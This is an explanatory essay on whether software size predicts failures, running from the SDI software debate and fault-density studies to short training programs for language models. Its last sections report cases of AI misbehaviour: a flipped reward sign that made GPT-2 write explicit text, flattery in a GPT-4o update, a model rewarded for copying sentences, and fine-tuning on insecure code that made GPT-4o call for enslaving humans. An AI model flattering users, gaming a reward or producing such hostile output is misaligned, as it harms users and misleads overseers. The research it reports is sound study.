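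The office concluded that there was "a significant probability" of a catastrophic software failure in the system's first battle. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989), a defence of the programme by a conservative research institute, noted that some newspapers had misread this as a prediction that SDI would fail. The office meant a probability large enough to take seriously. It attributed the risk to the uniqueness of the task, technology never used in battle, and requirements that would keep changing with Soviet actions. It thought that even modest goals would not allow high confidence.

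The office saw one way a government might reasonably proceed. A president and Congress might decide to trust software that had passed every test anyone could devise in peacetime, because the defence existed to deter an attack. If it deterred one, nobody would ever need to know whether the defence worked. McCarthy had similarly written in July 1985 that a deterrent does not have to be perfect. Here the two sides differed over the purpose of the defence, a question that neither the length of the program nor the quality of the tests could settle.

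### What the critics still said about size

Parnas addressed size itself in the last of his six features. He wrote that software becomes more difficult as the system grows and as the numbers of separately changeable subsystems and interfaces increase. Interfaces, where one part of a system passes information to another, can increase much faster than parts. If each of *n* subsystems exchanges information with all the others, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 interfaces, or 45 for ten subsystems and 4,950 for a hundred. In the larger system, a change to one subsystem might affect 99 others.

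The Eastport Study Group concluded in *Summer Study 1985* (1985) that the feasibility of the software depended much more on the system's architecture, meaning how designers divide the work among its parts, than on the choice of programming technique. The panel examined several defence contractors' designs that followed the Fletcher study closely and relied on a great deal of shared information. It judged them infeasible because they required excessively sophisticated software that nobody could test adequately.

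The panel preferred a loosely coordinated hierarchy of battle groups. The parts of a missile defence can act on incomplete local information because they do not need the single consistent record of every transaction that a bank's computers must keep. If a designer divided a hundred subsystems into ten groups of ten and connected each group to one command centre, there would be 45 interfaces inside each group and ten more to the centre. That makes 460 in total, compared with 4,950 if every subsystem were connected to every other.

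The panel also proposed loose coordination as an answer to the testing problem. It noted that nobody can test the whole American nuclear force either, but officers can estimate its performance from individual tests. If one type of missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 trials, they can expect about 80 per cent of such missiles to do so in a war, because one missile's malfunction does not usually cause another's. The panel wanted a defence whose parts were independent enough for the same reasoning to apply.

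The reasoning depends heavily on the interceptors failing independently, which they may not do if they all run copies of one program. If 1,000 interceptors each have an 80 per cent chance of working and fail independently, about 800 will work, and the number will nearly always fall between 760 and 840. If they instead share a fault that has a 20 per cent chance of disabling all of them in the same battle, but are otherwise perfect, the average is still 800, yet in one battle out of five none of them works. Tests of single interceptors would not reveal the fault if only a large attack could trigger it.

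The Office of Technology Assessment doubted that the panel's design would simplify the software as much as the panel hoped. A satellite that receives less information from others has to track more objects itself, and may have to tell warheads from decoys without help, so its program becomes more complex. Limiting satellites to exchanging a little information would not simplify the software much, because reliable procedures for sending a little are about as hard to write as procedures for sending a lot.

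Later writers often remembered the dispute as one about length. The Heritage Foundation said the critics' main complaint was that the software would be "too long and complex to work reliably". It replied that decentralised software would consist of small programs that were easier to test. Its example was Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for thousands of small interceptors in orbit, each with its own computer. The foundation also answered the objection about testing, saying that a computer cannot tell a simulated attack from a real one. That is true, but the designers of a simulation must still guess the enemy's tactics. Adams, in 1990, likewise named physical size as the main issue unique to SDI.

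The office gave size a smaller but not negligible role. It thought the complexity of the problem mattered more, and noted that complexity had no standard measure. Some supporters expected a good architecture to keep the SDI software no larger than the biggest existing systems, but the office found that none of the designs for the later stages of the defence seemed likely to do so. It also cited the computer scientist Jim Horning, who conjectured that every tenfold increase in the size of software brings new dominant problems. If he was right, the builders of a program ten times larger than any before it would have faced problems that nobody had yet met. Horning based his conjecture on personal observation, and Parnas supported his own claim about size only with "all of our experience".

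## Have larger programs proved less reliable?

The critics of the 1980s assumed that a larger program contains more faults. The estimate of 60,000 faults in ten million lines, based on Myers's numbers, also assumed that fault density stays the same as programs grow. Researchers have since compared size with faults in many real programs, nearly all of them much smaller than SDI's would have been.

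### Faults in whole systems

During the dispute over SDI, the Air Force's Rome Air Development Center was paying contractors to find out why some programs had so many more faults than others. *Methodology for Software Reliability Prediction* (McCall, Randall and colleagues, 1987) gathered records of 59 systems, from aircraft flight control to financial management, totalling more than five million lines of code. It divided the number of reported problems by the number of executable lines to get each system's fault density. Joseph Cavano, the centre's project engineer, wrote in the foreword that the worst Air Force programs were 390 times as error-prone as the best.

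Size explained almost none of this variation. McCall and colleagues fitted a straight line to fault density against size for the 49 systems whose line counts they had. The fit accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.018), and practically none without the two largest systems. Systems of 10,000 to 50,000 lines averaged 7.4 faults per thousand lines, those of 50,000 to 100,000 averaged 19.5, and those above 100,000 averaged 8.8.

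If fault density does not depend on size, the total number of faults grows in proportion to size, as the critics assumed. But size is a poor guide for comparing programs from different makers. At the extremes of that 390-fold range in density, a program of 26,000 lines could contain as many faults as one of ten million lines.

The largest system in the comparison had about 1.7 million lines, so the study cannot show whether density would rise at ten million, where Horning conjectured that new kinds of problem would appear. Problem reports also include only the faults that someone noticed, which can make a thoroughly tested program look worse than a neglected one.

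A program's reliability seems to depend more on how people write and check it than on its length. McCall and colleagues repeated a rule of thumb that about one statement in a hundred contains a fault when formal testing starts. In *Taking Software Seriously* (2005), the safety specialist Peter Ladkin wrote that he and three colleagues put good practice at the time at less than one fault per thousand lines of delivered code. The best results he knew of came from the company Praxis High Integrity Systems, which had measured 0.22 faults per thousand lines in a 27,000-line system for landing helicopters on ships and 0.04 in a 100,000-line smart-card project.

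At those densities, a program of ten million lines would have 100,000 faults at the start of testing, up to 10,000 on delivery if its makers followed good practice, and 400 if they matched Praxis's best. Even 400 faults is far from Ralston's millions of correct lines. The smart-card project was a hundredth of that size, so its methods might not have worked as well on a program as large as SDI's.

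### Faults in modules

Most later studies compared modules within a single project. This keeps the programmers, the language and the testing roughly the same, so the effect of size should be easier to see. One of the first, *Software Errors and Complexity* (Basili and Perricone, 1982; published in a journal in 1984), examined the changes programmers made while developing a medium-sized satellite program. *Module Size & Defect Density* (Malaiya, 2000) reproduced the study's figures for 370 modules.

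| Lines in the module | Modules | Average count of independent paths | Faults per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 50 | 258 | 6.0 | 16.0 |
| 51 to 100 | 70 | 17.9 | 12.6 |
| 101 to 150 | 26 | 28.1 | 12.4 |
| 151 to 200 | 13 | 52.7 | 7.6 |
| over 200 | 3 | 60.0 | 6.4 |

The smallest modules had two and a half times the fault density of the largest, the opposite of what one would expect if length caused faults. However, the largest group contained only three modules.

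McCall and colleagues got contradictory results when they compared parts within systems by size. In a radar command system, modules under 200 lines had 85 faults per thousand lines, while those over 3,000 lines had 4. When they combined two other systems, the 15 parts under 200 lines had no reported faults, and the larger parts had about 1.5 per thousand lines. They concluded that size and fault rate had no consistent relationship.

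Some of the falling curves may result from dividing faults by lines. The Shape of Code's *impact of function size on number of reported faults* (2020) points out that if every function had the same number of reported faults, a graph of faults per line would still slope downwards as functions got longer. One fault is a density of 40 per thousand lines in a 25-line function and 4 per thousand in a 250-line function. A falling curve therefore shows that faults increase more slowly than lines, but not that adding lines makes a module safer.

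Hatton (1997), in *Reexamining the Fault Density–Component Size Connection*, argued that medium-sized components were proportionately the most reliable and that there may be limits on how low a fault density anyone can achieve. Sheffield Hallam University's *Component size* gives his best size as about 200 to 400 lines. Very small components may be less reliable because they need many connections to each other, and programmers make mistakes in those connections.

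Hatton drew on several earlier studies and, according to Pipitone's *Paper* (2009), a blog post about the article, took the number of faults to grow with the logarithm of a component's size. On that rule, doubling a component from 200 to 400 lines would add only about 13 per cent to its faults. Hatton based his explanation on the psychologist George Miller's observation that people can hold only about seven items in short-term memory.

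Malaiya expressed the idea of a best size as a formula, in which a module of *s* lines has a fault density of *a*/*s* + *b* + *cs*. The first term represents faults that come with every module, however short, the second faults that come with every line, and the third faults that become more common as the module grows. The density is lowest when *s* = √(*a*/*c*). For example, if *a* is half a fault per module and the best size is 300 lines, the first and third terms together add about 10 faults per thousand lines to a 50-line module, 3 to a 300-line module and 6 to a 1,000-line module.

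These curves concern how programmers divide a program into modules, while the critics' premise concerned its total length. SDI's programmers could have split ten million lines into 200,000 modules of 50 lines or about 33,000 modules of 300 lines. If Hatton was right, the program would have had fewer faults with the larger modules, even though its length was the same.

Norman Fenton and Niclas Ohlsson (2000) studied modules from two releases of a large commercial telecommunications system, 140 from the first and 246 from the second. About a fifth of the modules contained roughly 60 per cent of the faults that testers found before release. Module size did not explain this concentration, and Fenton and Ohlsson found no evidence for earlier claims linking module size to fault density.

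Their most surprising result, as *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics* describes it, was that almost all the faults testers found before release were in modules that then showed almost no faults in operation. If this were generally true, a high fault density in testing would not be a sign of an unreliable product.

Two later studies did not confirm that result. Andersson and Runeson (2007), in *A replicated quantitative analysis of fault distributions in complex software systems*, repeated the analysis on three successive telecommunications projects. Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić (2013), in *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems*, did the same with five releases of another telecommunications system. According to the entry *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system* in FORRT's catalogue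 of replication attempts, both teams found that the same modules tended to have many faults both before and after release.

### Counting paths instead of lines

Researchers have used length as a stand-in for complexity since at least 1971, when Akiyama proposed a formula for predicting a module's fault density from its size, according to the survey *Software Metrics*. In 1976 Thomas McCabe proposed a more direct measure, cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a piece of code. If the code has one entrance and one exit, the count is the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one. A module with three "if" statements in a row has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible paths, but McCabe's count is 4, because combinations of four basic paths produce all eight.

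McCabe's count of independent paths mostly tracks length because programmers add decision points at a fairly steady rate. In Basili and Perricone's modules, the count rises from each size group to the next. If the average module falls in the middle of its group, there is one path for roughly every three to four and a half lines. This estimate leaves out the largest group, which has no upper limit and therefore no midpoint.

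A measure that follows length this closely can add little to a line count. McCall and colleagues checked this on 45 parts of two systems, one for military training and one for emergencies at a nuclear power plant. Lines of code accounted for 72 per cent of the variation in the number of problem reports, compared with 49 per cent for McCabe's count. Fenton and Ohlsson did not find the popular complexity measures to be good predictors of faulty modules either.

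Cavano was more hopeful in his foreword to a companion guidebook, also by McCall and colleagues. He noted evidence that a component's fault density doubles once its complexity passes certain thresholds, but admitted that nobody knew whether the complexity caused the extra faults. The satellite modules with the most paths had the fewest faults per line, which doesn't fit this pattern.

### Faults that almost never cause a failure

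Some faults cause a failure every day, while others may not cause one for centuries because the inputs that trigger them are so rare. The best-known evidence comes from Edward Adams of IBM (not the Adams who wrote the 1990 thesis), who studied the design errors that customers reported in IBM's software from 1975 to 1980. According to Ladkin, a third of the reports concerned faults that Edward Adams expected to cause a failure less than once in 60,000 months of operation, or 5,000 years. IBM could learn of such faults only because it had so many customers. A program running on 5,000 computers accumulates 60,000 months of operation every year.

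Suppose a program has 21 faults. One causes a failure every month. The other twenty each cause a failure once in 5,000 years, so together they cause one about every 250 years. Fixing only the frequent fault would reduce failures to about one every 250 years, whereas fixing all twenty rare ones would remove 95 per cent of the faults and still leave the program failing every month.

The number of faults in a program and its fault density are not enough to predict how often it will fail. In the Rome centre's data, programs for strategic systems, such as ground-based command systems and communication switches, had about 9 faults per thousand lines, while production programs, such as accounting and data-processing systems, had 3.6. Yet in use, the strategic programs failed about 11 times per thousand hours and the production programs 198 times. McCall and colleagues thought that more testing removes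 most of the faults in critical programs before use. They had failure rates for only a few systems in each group, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

The software of AT&T's No. 4 ESS telephone exchange had the lowest failure rate in the collection, even though it was a large program with more than two million words of machine code. Each exchange had about one software failure every two months.

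These findings weaken the argument that SDI would have failed because faults remained in its software. Most of those faults might have been the kind that cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation, since testers tend to remove the faults that cause frequent failures first. But Edward Adams's rates describe ordinary work by IBM's customers. A fault triggered only by an unusual input may cause no trouble in thousands of years of peacetime operation and then cause a failure in the first minute of an attack, if the attack supplies that input. His figures give no estimate of how likely that would have been.

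### Why large programs worked better than expected

Tony Hoare, a British computer scientist known for his work on program proofs, asked in a 1996 paper why so many large programs worked although nobody had proved them correct. According to AcaWiki's short summary of the paper, *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, he estimated that professionally written code contains 1 to 10 errors per thousand lines, any of which could be disastrous. Yet software errors explained only about ten of the several thousand deaths attributed to dependence on computers, and critical real-time systems with tens of millions of lines were working.

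Hoare attributed software's reliability to good management, testing, debugging, programming methods and over-engineering. Over-engineering means building in more protection than a correct program would need, such as routines that check the program's data while it runs and repair any errors. These routines can keep a fault from causing a failure even if nobody finds the fault.

Hoare's examples count strongly against Ralston's claim that software as large as SDI's was bound to fail. They count less against Parnas, who argued that people come to trust programs by using them, because the systems Hoare observed were in daily use and their owners had been finding and repairing the serious faults. The death count also leaves out failures that cost only money and projects their owners abandoned before the software could hurt anyone.

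The Space Shuttle's flight software is a harder case for critics, because a serious failure could have killed the crew. The National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) describes a flight program of about 420,000 lines, plus 1.4 million lines of support software for building and testing it. About 275 people maintained the code, and NASA checked each new release for six to nine months before it flew. At the time of that account, no crew had ever needed to switch to the backup system in flight.

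Whenever the team found a fault, they removed it, looked for its root cause, corrected the step in their procedures that had let it through, and searched the rest of the program for similar faults. Charles Fishman reported in *Fast Company* in 1996 that the last three versions of the program had one error each, and the last eleven had 17 in total. The group's budget was $35 million a year, or about $83 per line of flight code.

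One error in 420,000 lines is 0.0024 per thousand lines, a seventeenth of the Praxis smart-card figure. If a team had matched that rate in ten million lines, about 24 faults would have remained. With the same number of lines per person, the project would have needed about 6,500 people and more than 800 million dollars a year. The government could have paid that much, since Congress gave SDI over three billion dollars a year in the late 1980s. It is much less certain that 6,500 people could have worked as carefully as 275, because the connections between teams multiply as a project grows.

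The shuttle's programmers also had advantages that more funding could not have given SDI. They had revised the same program since the first flights in 1981, and they learned from each mission what to expect on the next. Engineers could describe the conditions of a launch or landing in advance and rehearse them in simulators. Even so, the National Research Council did not think tests and flights alone could establish the software's safety, and it relied partly on evidence about how the team worked.

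### Missile defence since SDI

Armies have since used missile defences in combat, though on a far smaller scale than Reagan proposed. The best-documented software failure occurred in the Gulf War on 25 February 1991, when a Patriot battery failed to fire at an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second and stored the number 0.1 in 24 binary digits, which cannot represent it exactly, so each tick added an error of about a ten-millionth of a second. After 100 hours of continuous running, the error had grown to about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched for the missile in the wrong place.

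A single rounded number caused this failure, and it could have done the same in a program of 500 lines. The fault was nearly harmless as long as crews restarted the computer every few hours, and Army officials had not expected them to leave it running for days. Programmers had written a correction before the attack, but it reached Dhahran the day after. The failure clearly illustrates Parnas's points that a fault can depend on conditions of use and that fixing faults as they appear in use can come too late for the first victims.

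The nearest existing equivalent of SDI's battle-management software is the Missile Defense Agency's Command and Control, Battle Management and Communications system. It connects radars and satellites with several kinds of interceptor, including those in Alaska and California that protect the United States against long-range missiles. The agency fielded a modest first version in 2004 and has extended it in stages, as those of Parnas's critics who opposed all-at-once construction would have wanted. The agency does not appear to have published the system's length in lines of code, fault density or failure rate.

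The intercept tests cannot fill that gap. The interceptors in Alaska and California have hit their targets in a little over half of their tests, but a miss can come from a rocket motor or a sensor as well as from a program. In a December 2004 test, an interceptor shut itself down before launch, and the agency blamed a minor software problem. Patriot batteries and American warships have shot down ballistic missiles in recent wars, which is the kind of evidence Parnas valued. But it is weak evidence of how a defence would perform against hundreds of long-range missiles with decoys, because none has faced such an attack.

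Golden Dome is a new attempt to defend the whole country. President Donald Trump ordered it in January 2025, at first under the name Iron Dome for America. In May he put General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force in charge, estimated the cost at 175 billion dollars, and promised to have it working by the end of his term. Like SDI, it would use weapons in orbit, and its command-and-control software would have to connect them with satellites and ground-based interceptors. Contractors have been developing prototypes of that software, but most of the design is secret. The Defense Department appears to have published neither an estimate of the software's size nor a figure for how reliable it must be.

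Some of the software may consist of trained neural networks. In December 2025 the Missile Defense Agency announced the first companies eligible for work under SHIELD, a set of contracts worth up to 151 billion dollars that it can use for Golden Dome. In the announcement, the agency called for artificial intelligence and machine learning wherever possible, but did not specify whether trained networks would identify warheads, assign interceptors or only help engineers with design. If a network had to tell warheads from decoys, its decisions would depend mostly on its parameters, which even an exact count of the program's lines would leave out.

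## If the training program is short, where can mistakes enter?

A program that trains a language model can be 200 lines long. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote one to teach people how such models work, and in *microgpt* (2026) he called it the full algorithm and wrote that "everything else is just efficiency". SDI's programmers would have had to get about ten million lines right. If mistakes can enter only through lines that people write, a neural network has very few places for them.

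### What the line count leaves out

Karpathy's training programs have grown much more slowly than the networks they train.

| Program | Lines | What it trains | What it runs on |
|---|---|---|---|
| microgpt | 200 | a network of 4,192 parameters that makes up first names | Python alone |
| nanoGPT | about 600 | a copy of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters | Python and PyTorch |
| nanochat | about 8,000 | a small chat model | Python, PyTorch and some Rust |

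The parameter count for microgpt comes from *DS 6042 · Lab 02* (2026), a university course page built around the program. *nanoGPT* consists mainly of two files of about 300 lines each, one for the training loop and one for the network. On a machine with eight graphics processors, it can reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, in about four days. That network has about 30,000 times as many parameters as microgpt's, but nanoGPT's code is only three times as long. The extra lines in nanochat cover the other things a chat model needs, including a web page where people can talk to it. Willison (2025) reports in *nanochat* that four hours and about 100 dollars are enough to train a model that can just about hold a conversation.

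These counts leave out the software these programs run on. Microgpt does one small calculation at a time in Python, which would be far too slow for a large network. The two longer programs use PyTorch, a library that spreads the arithmetic over graphics processors and works out the slope of the loss for every parameter. PyTorch has well over a million lines. It relies on Nvidia's libraries and on an operating system, usually Linux, whose kernel passed 40 million lines in early 2025. That is about as long as the highest estimate for SDI in Adams's thesis, although most of the kernel is drivers for hardware that any one machine does not have.

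Parnas held that people come to trust software by using it. By that standard, PyTorch and Linux deserve far more trust than SDI's software could have, because millions of people run them every day and report faults. But users report only the faults they notice, and a fault in training software can be hard to notice.

Until October 2024, Transformers, a popular library from the company Hugging Face, had a fault in how it averaged losses. To save memory, a trainer often splits a batch of text into smaller pieces, computes the loss on each and averages the results. The library gave every piece equal weight, even when the pieces contained different numbers of tokens (words or parts of words). If one piece has 10 tokens with an average loss of 2, and another has 90 tokens with an average loss of 1, the correct average is 1.1, but the library would have computed 1.5. Networks still learned, only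 slightly worse than they should have, so the fault went unfixed until the developers of Unsloth, a tool for adapting models, pointed it out.

A large language model also needs programs that prepare its data. These are unusually easy to see for Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), because the institute published the code and data along with the parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists seven code repositories. Two train the models, three filter, deduplicate and mix the data, and two test the results. For some of the data, the team also used olmOCR, a neural network that turns scientific PDFs into plain text. If it misreads a formula, the mistake goes into the training data even if every line of code is correct.

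### One wrong sign

Even a short program can contain a mistake that ruins everything it produces. The update rule for the one-parameter network described earlier subtracts the step size times the slope, so that *w* moves from 1 towards 3. If a programmer types a plus instead of the minus, *w* goes to 0.2 and then to −0.92, while the loss rises from 16 to 31 to 61. Anyone watching the loss would stop the run within seconds, which is why most sign errors are harmless.

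At OpenAI in 2019, a team made a sign error that did not look like one. They were training a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to write in a particular style. People compared four continuations of a text and chose the best, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. The team then adjusted the language model so that it would score well with the reward model without drifting too far from ordinary English. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, give the quantity that training was meant to maximise:

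*R* = *r* − *β* log(*π*/*ρ*)

Here *r* is the reward model's score for a text, *π* is the probability the model being trained gives that text, and *ρ* is the probability the original model gave it. The constant *β* sets how strongly the penalty discourages drift from the original model. If a programmer flips the sign of all of *R*, training also rewards drift, and the model soon writes gibberish.

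While tidying the code, the team introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward and also the sign of the penalty. In effect, training maximised −*r* − *β* log(*π*/*ρ*), so the model learned to write the texts that people would rate lowest, in fluent English. The instructions had told people to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model came to write nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The team was asleep during the run and found out only when it had finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggested letting anyone rating the texts halt the training, just as workers in Toyota's factories can pull a cord to stop the production line.

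Karpathy gave other examples in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019), an essay on his own working habits. A programmer may limit the loss by mistake instead of the size of the updates, so that training ignores the most unusual examples. Or an off-by-one error may put the word a model is supposed to predict into its input. The program usually still runs to the end without an error message. Programmers can often check ordinary software on inputs whose right output they know, but nobody knows in advance the right values of 774 million parameters, so a training program's output can't be checked this way.

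Large developers have disclosed similar mistakes more recently. Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) that early versions were too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set the model up. It traced the problem largely to a set of training examples that had been left out by accident, and restored them. In documents published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed the model's private reasoning to the code that assigned rewards in about 8 per cent of the episodes of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The company wants to avoid basing rewards on that reasoning, because a model rewarded for reassuring thoughts may learn to write them regardless of what it does.

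Mistakes can enter through the choice of what to reward, even when the code works as intended. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users, and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. As far as anyone has reported, the code did what its programmers wanted.

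We can't calculate a fault density from these cases as we can for ordinary programs, because developers decide which mistakes to publish. But the cases show that the number of lines is a poor guide to the damage a mistake does. The omission of examples at Anthropic could have happened without any wrong instruction, and Ziegler's bug was a sign error.

### The specification as the program

In 1985 some people hoped that computers would write the SDI software. Programmers would write a specification, a precise statement of what the software had to do, and an "automatic programming" system would turn it into a program. Parnas had heard this hope throughout his career, and one of his eight essays was about it.

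Parnas traced the term "automatic programming" to a 1940s paper by Saul Gorn, who worked at the Army's Aberdeen Proving Ground. Programmers then punched holes in paper tape, and Gorn asked whether a machine could punch the right holes when someone typed a short code for each instruction. It could, though nobody would now call this automatic programming. People later used the same term for Fortran. Parnas concluded that it had always been a "euphemism" for programming in a higher-level language than programmers already had. If a specification describes the steps of a calculation, writing it is writing a program, so the work has only moved to the specification.

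Parnas acknowledged that a specification can also state the result without the steps. He thought programs generated from such specifications would be woefully inefficient, and he did not expect the approach to be practical for systems with limited computers and strict deadlines. He also noted that people had made mistakes in these specifications, just as they do in programs. For SDI, nobody had the information to write one that could be trusted.

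Training a neural network is automatic programming of this second kind. The examples specify the desired results, and the training code searches for parameters that produce them. Parnas was too pessimistic about its practicality, since it now produces systems that nobody knows how to program by hand. He was right that it takes an enormous amount of computation, but his point about mistakes does not depend on efficiency.

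Karpathy's essay *Software 2.0* (2017) compares training a neural network to compiling a program. He describes the source code as the dataset, which defines the desired behaviour, and the architecture, which gives a rough skeleton. Training compiles these into the finished network. Because teams increasingly share the same architectures and training systems, he expected most of the programming to consist of collecting, cleaning and labelling data.

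If the training data counts as source code, the source code is no longer short and the size argument applies again. At 40 bytes a line, SDI's ten million lines of code would have filled about 0.4 gigabytes. The pretraining data for the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 fills 23.7 terabytes, about 60,000 times as much.

However, a wrong sentence in a dataset is much less dangerous than a wrong line in a program. Suppose the one-parameter network has 100 examples instead of one, all with *x* = 2, and 99 are correctly labelled *y* = 6 while one is wrongly labelled *y* = −6. The value of *w* with the lowest loss is 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × (−3) = 2.94, close to the correct value of 3. A compiler doesn't average a wrong line with the correct lines around it. Real data contains such errors. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) calls flipped choices "ubiquitous" in the human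 judgements that developers use to train language models, and proposes a training method that allows for them.

Averaging stops helping when the errors are all in the same direction. If half the labels in the example were wrong, the best *w* would be 0, and if all were wrong it would be −3. Ziegler and colleagues had a similar problem in another experiment, where they used 60,000 human comparisons to train GPT-2 to write summaries. They told the people making the comparisons to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. The trained model copied whole sentences 71 per cent of the time when it summarised Reddit posts and 98 per cent of the time when it summarised news articles.

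The training went very well by its own measure, with raters preferring the model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96 per cent of the time. But Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters were just checking for copied sentences, which was quick and usually ensured that the summary was accurate. The raters' choices matched the team's on only 46 per cent of these comparisons. Guessing among the four options would have given 25 per cent, and team members agreed with each other only about 60 per cent of the time. Checking the code would not have revealed this problem, because the model had learned it from the data.

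### How much of a network comes from its code?

Information theory offers a way to measure how much a short program and its data can put into a network. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A billion zeros have very low complexity, since one line of code can print them. A record of a billion coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a billion bits, because there is no pattern for a shorter program to use. In symbols, the complexity of a string *y* is

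*K*(*y*) = min { length of *P* : program *P* prints *y* }

Changing the programming language changes *K* by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator from one language to the other. No general method can find the shortest program, so in practice people can only give upper limits on *K*. A network's description length, the number of bits in the shortest exact description anyone has found, is one such limit.

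Suppose that training is repeatable, so that the same code, data and random seed always produce the same parameters down to the last bit. (The seed is the number that starts the random-number generator.) Then anyone can write a program that contains the code, the data and the seed, carries out the training and prints the parameters *θ*. The shortest program that prints *θ* can't be longer than this one, so

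*K*(*θ*) ≤ code + data + seed + *c*

where every term is a length in bits and *c* is a small constant for the instructions that join the parts together. The number of parameters does not appear, so the limit hardly moves when a programmer widens a layer by changing a couple of characters of code.

For microgpt, the limit is smaller than the size of the parameters. Its 4,192 parameters, stored as Python's usual 64-bit numbers, take up about 34 kilobytes. *Micro-GPT art project by Andrej Karpathy*, an annotated copy of the code, includes the line that fixes the random seed at 42, so rerunning the script on the same names should produce the same network. The course page gives a dataset of 32,033 names, but Karpathy's script trains for 1,000 steps and uses one name in each. A thousand names at about seven bytes each take up 7 kilobytes, and 200 lines of code at 40 bytes each take up 8. The code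 and names therefore describe the network exactly in about 15 kilobytes, less than half the size of its parameter file.

The comparison gives a very different result for Olmo 3. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) count the data for the 7-billion-parameter version at four bytes a token and store its parameters at 16 bits each. They found that ordinary zip compression shrinks the parameter file by about 20 per cent.

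| Part of the description | Size in gigabytes |
|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 23,700 |
| Midtraining data | 600 |
| Post-training data | 180 |
| Code, if it were as long as SDI's ten million lines | 0.4 |
| Total | about 24,500 |
| The parameters themselves | 14 |
| The parameters after zip compression | 11 |

The training recipe, including its data, is about 1,750 times as long as the parameters it produces, so it gives no useful limit on this network's complexity. Listing the parameters is a far shorter description. Compressing the data would not change this, because the parameter file has only one bit for every 55 training tokens, and nobody can compress ordinary text nearly that much.

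The inequality is more useful in another form. Someone who already has the data needs only the code and the seed to reproduce the parameters, so

*K*(*θ* given the data) ≤ code + seed + *c*

If a training run is repeatable, the 14 gigabytes of parameters contain no information beyond what is in the data, the code and a seed. Nanochat's 8,000 lines of code would come to about 320 kilobytes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues leave library code out of their program lengths, and they concede that someone could abuse this rule by moving a whole program into a library. But even ten million lines of library code would come to 0.4 gigabytes, a small fraction of the parameter file. So the incompressible information in the parameters came mostly from the data.

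The real training of Olmo 3 did not meet the repeatability condition. Computers round their sums, so the order of addition can change the result. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. When a thousand processors finish their work in a different order each time, the sums differ slightly, and the differences grow over a long run. Ettinger and colleagues also report crashes and restarts. For the 32-billion-parameter version they merged the results of two parallel runs, and they repeated the later training stages with different settings.

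A complete description would have to record these events. Choosing one run out of 1,024 adds only 10 bits, but a record of every rounding difference could be very long. Without it, the recipe describes a network much like Olmo 3 rather than the exact file, which nobody appears to have reproduced bit for bit. A close copy may be good enough for finding where mistakes come from, but the inequality no longer strictly holds.

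In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues estimated how much a network stores by training hundreds of models, with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, on strings of random tokens. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, a model that has learned nothing needs 11 bits to encode each token, and any reduction below 11 bits measures what the model has memorised. As they trained a model on more strings, the total reduction rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

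At that rate, the smaller Olmo 3 could hold about 3.2 gigabytes, which is less than a quarter of its parameter file and about one part in 7,800 of its training data, so it can't have stored most of what it read. Doubling the precision of the numbers from 16 to 32 bits raised the estimate only from about 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter, so the extra digits store little. The estimate is an average over fairly small models with a particular design, and it measures how much they store in ordinary training, which could be less than their parameters could hold. It is still better evidence of how much a network stores than the 14-gigabyte file size. Compressing the weights and using measures from learning theory are other ways to estimate how complicated a network is.

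Even 3.2 gigabytes equals 80 million lines of source code at 40 bytes a line, so a network of that size is not small by the standards of the 1980s. But a count of bits does not distinguish design decisions from memorised text, such as a line of poetry.

A small amount of information can also change a model's behaviour a great deal. Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for the shortest programs that would make a trained model good at a new task. Without one, none of their three models solved more than 29.6 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the larger Olmo 3 to 72.2 per cent. The model had already learned most of what it needed, and the program only brought it out. A small mistake late in training might bring out harmful behaviour in the same way.

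### When bad data spreads

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and receives code with a security hole and no warning. The examples were only about programming. Then they asked the model about other subjects, such as what it wished for or what it thought of humans and AI.

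On eight questions the team selected, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did. On a wider set fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent. A version trained on secure code did not change in this way.

Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the requests, so that users asked for it for a class on computer security. This model did not become hostile. An inspector who looked only at the code would have found the same faults in both datasets, though only one was dangerous.

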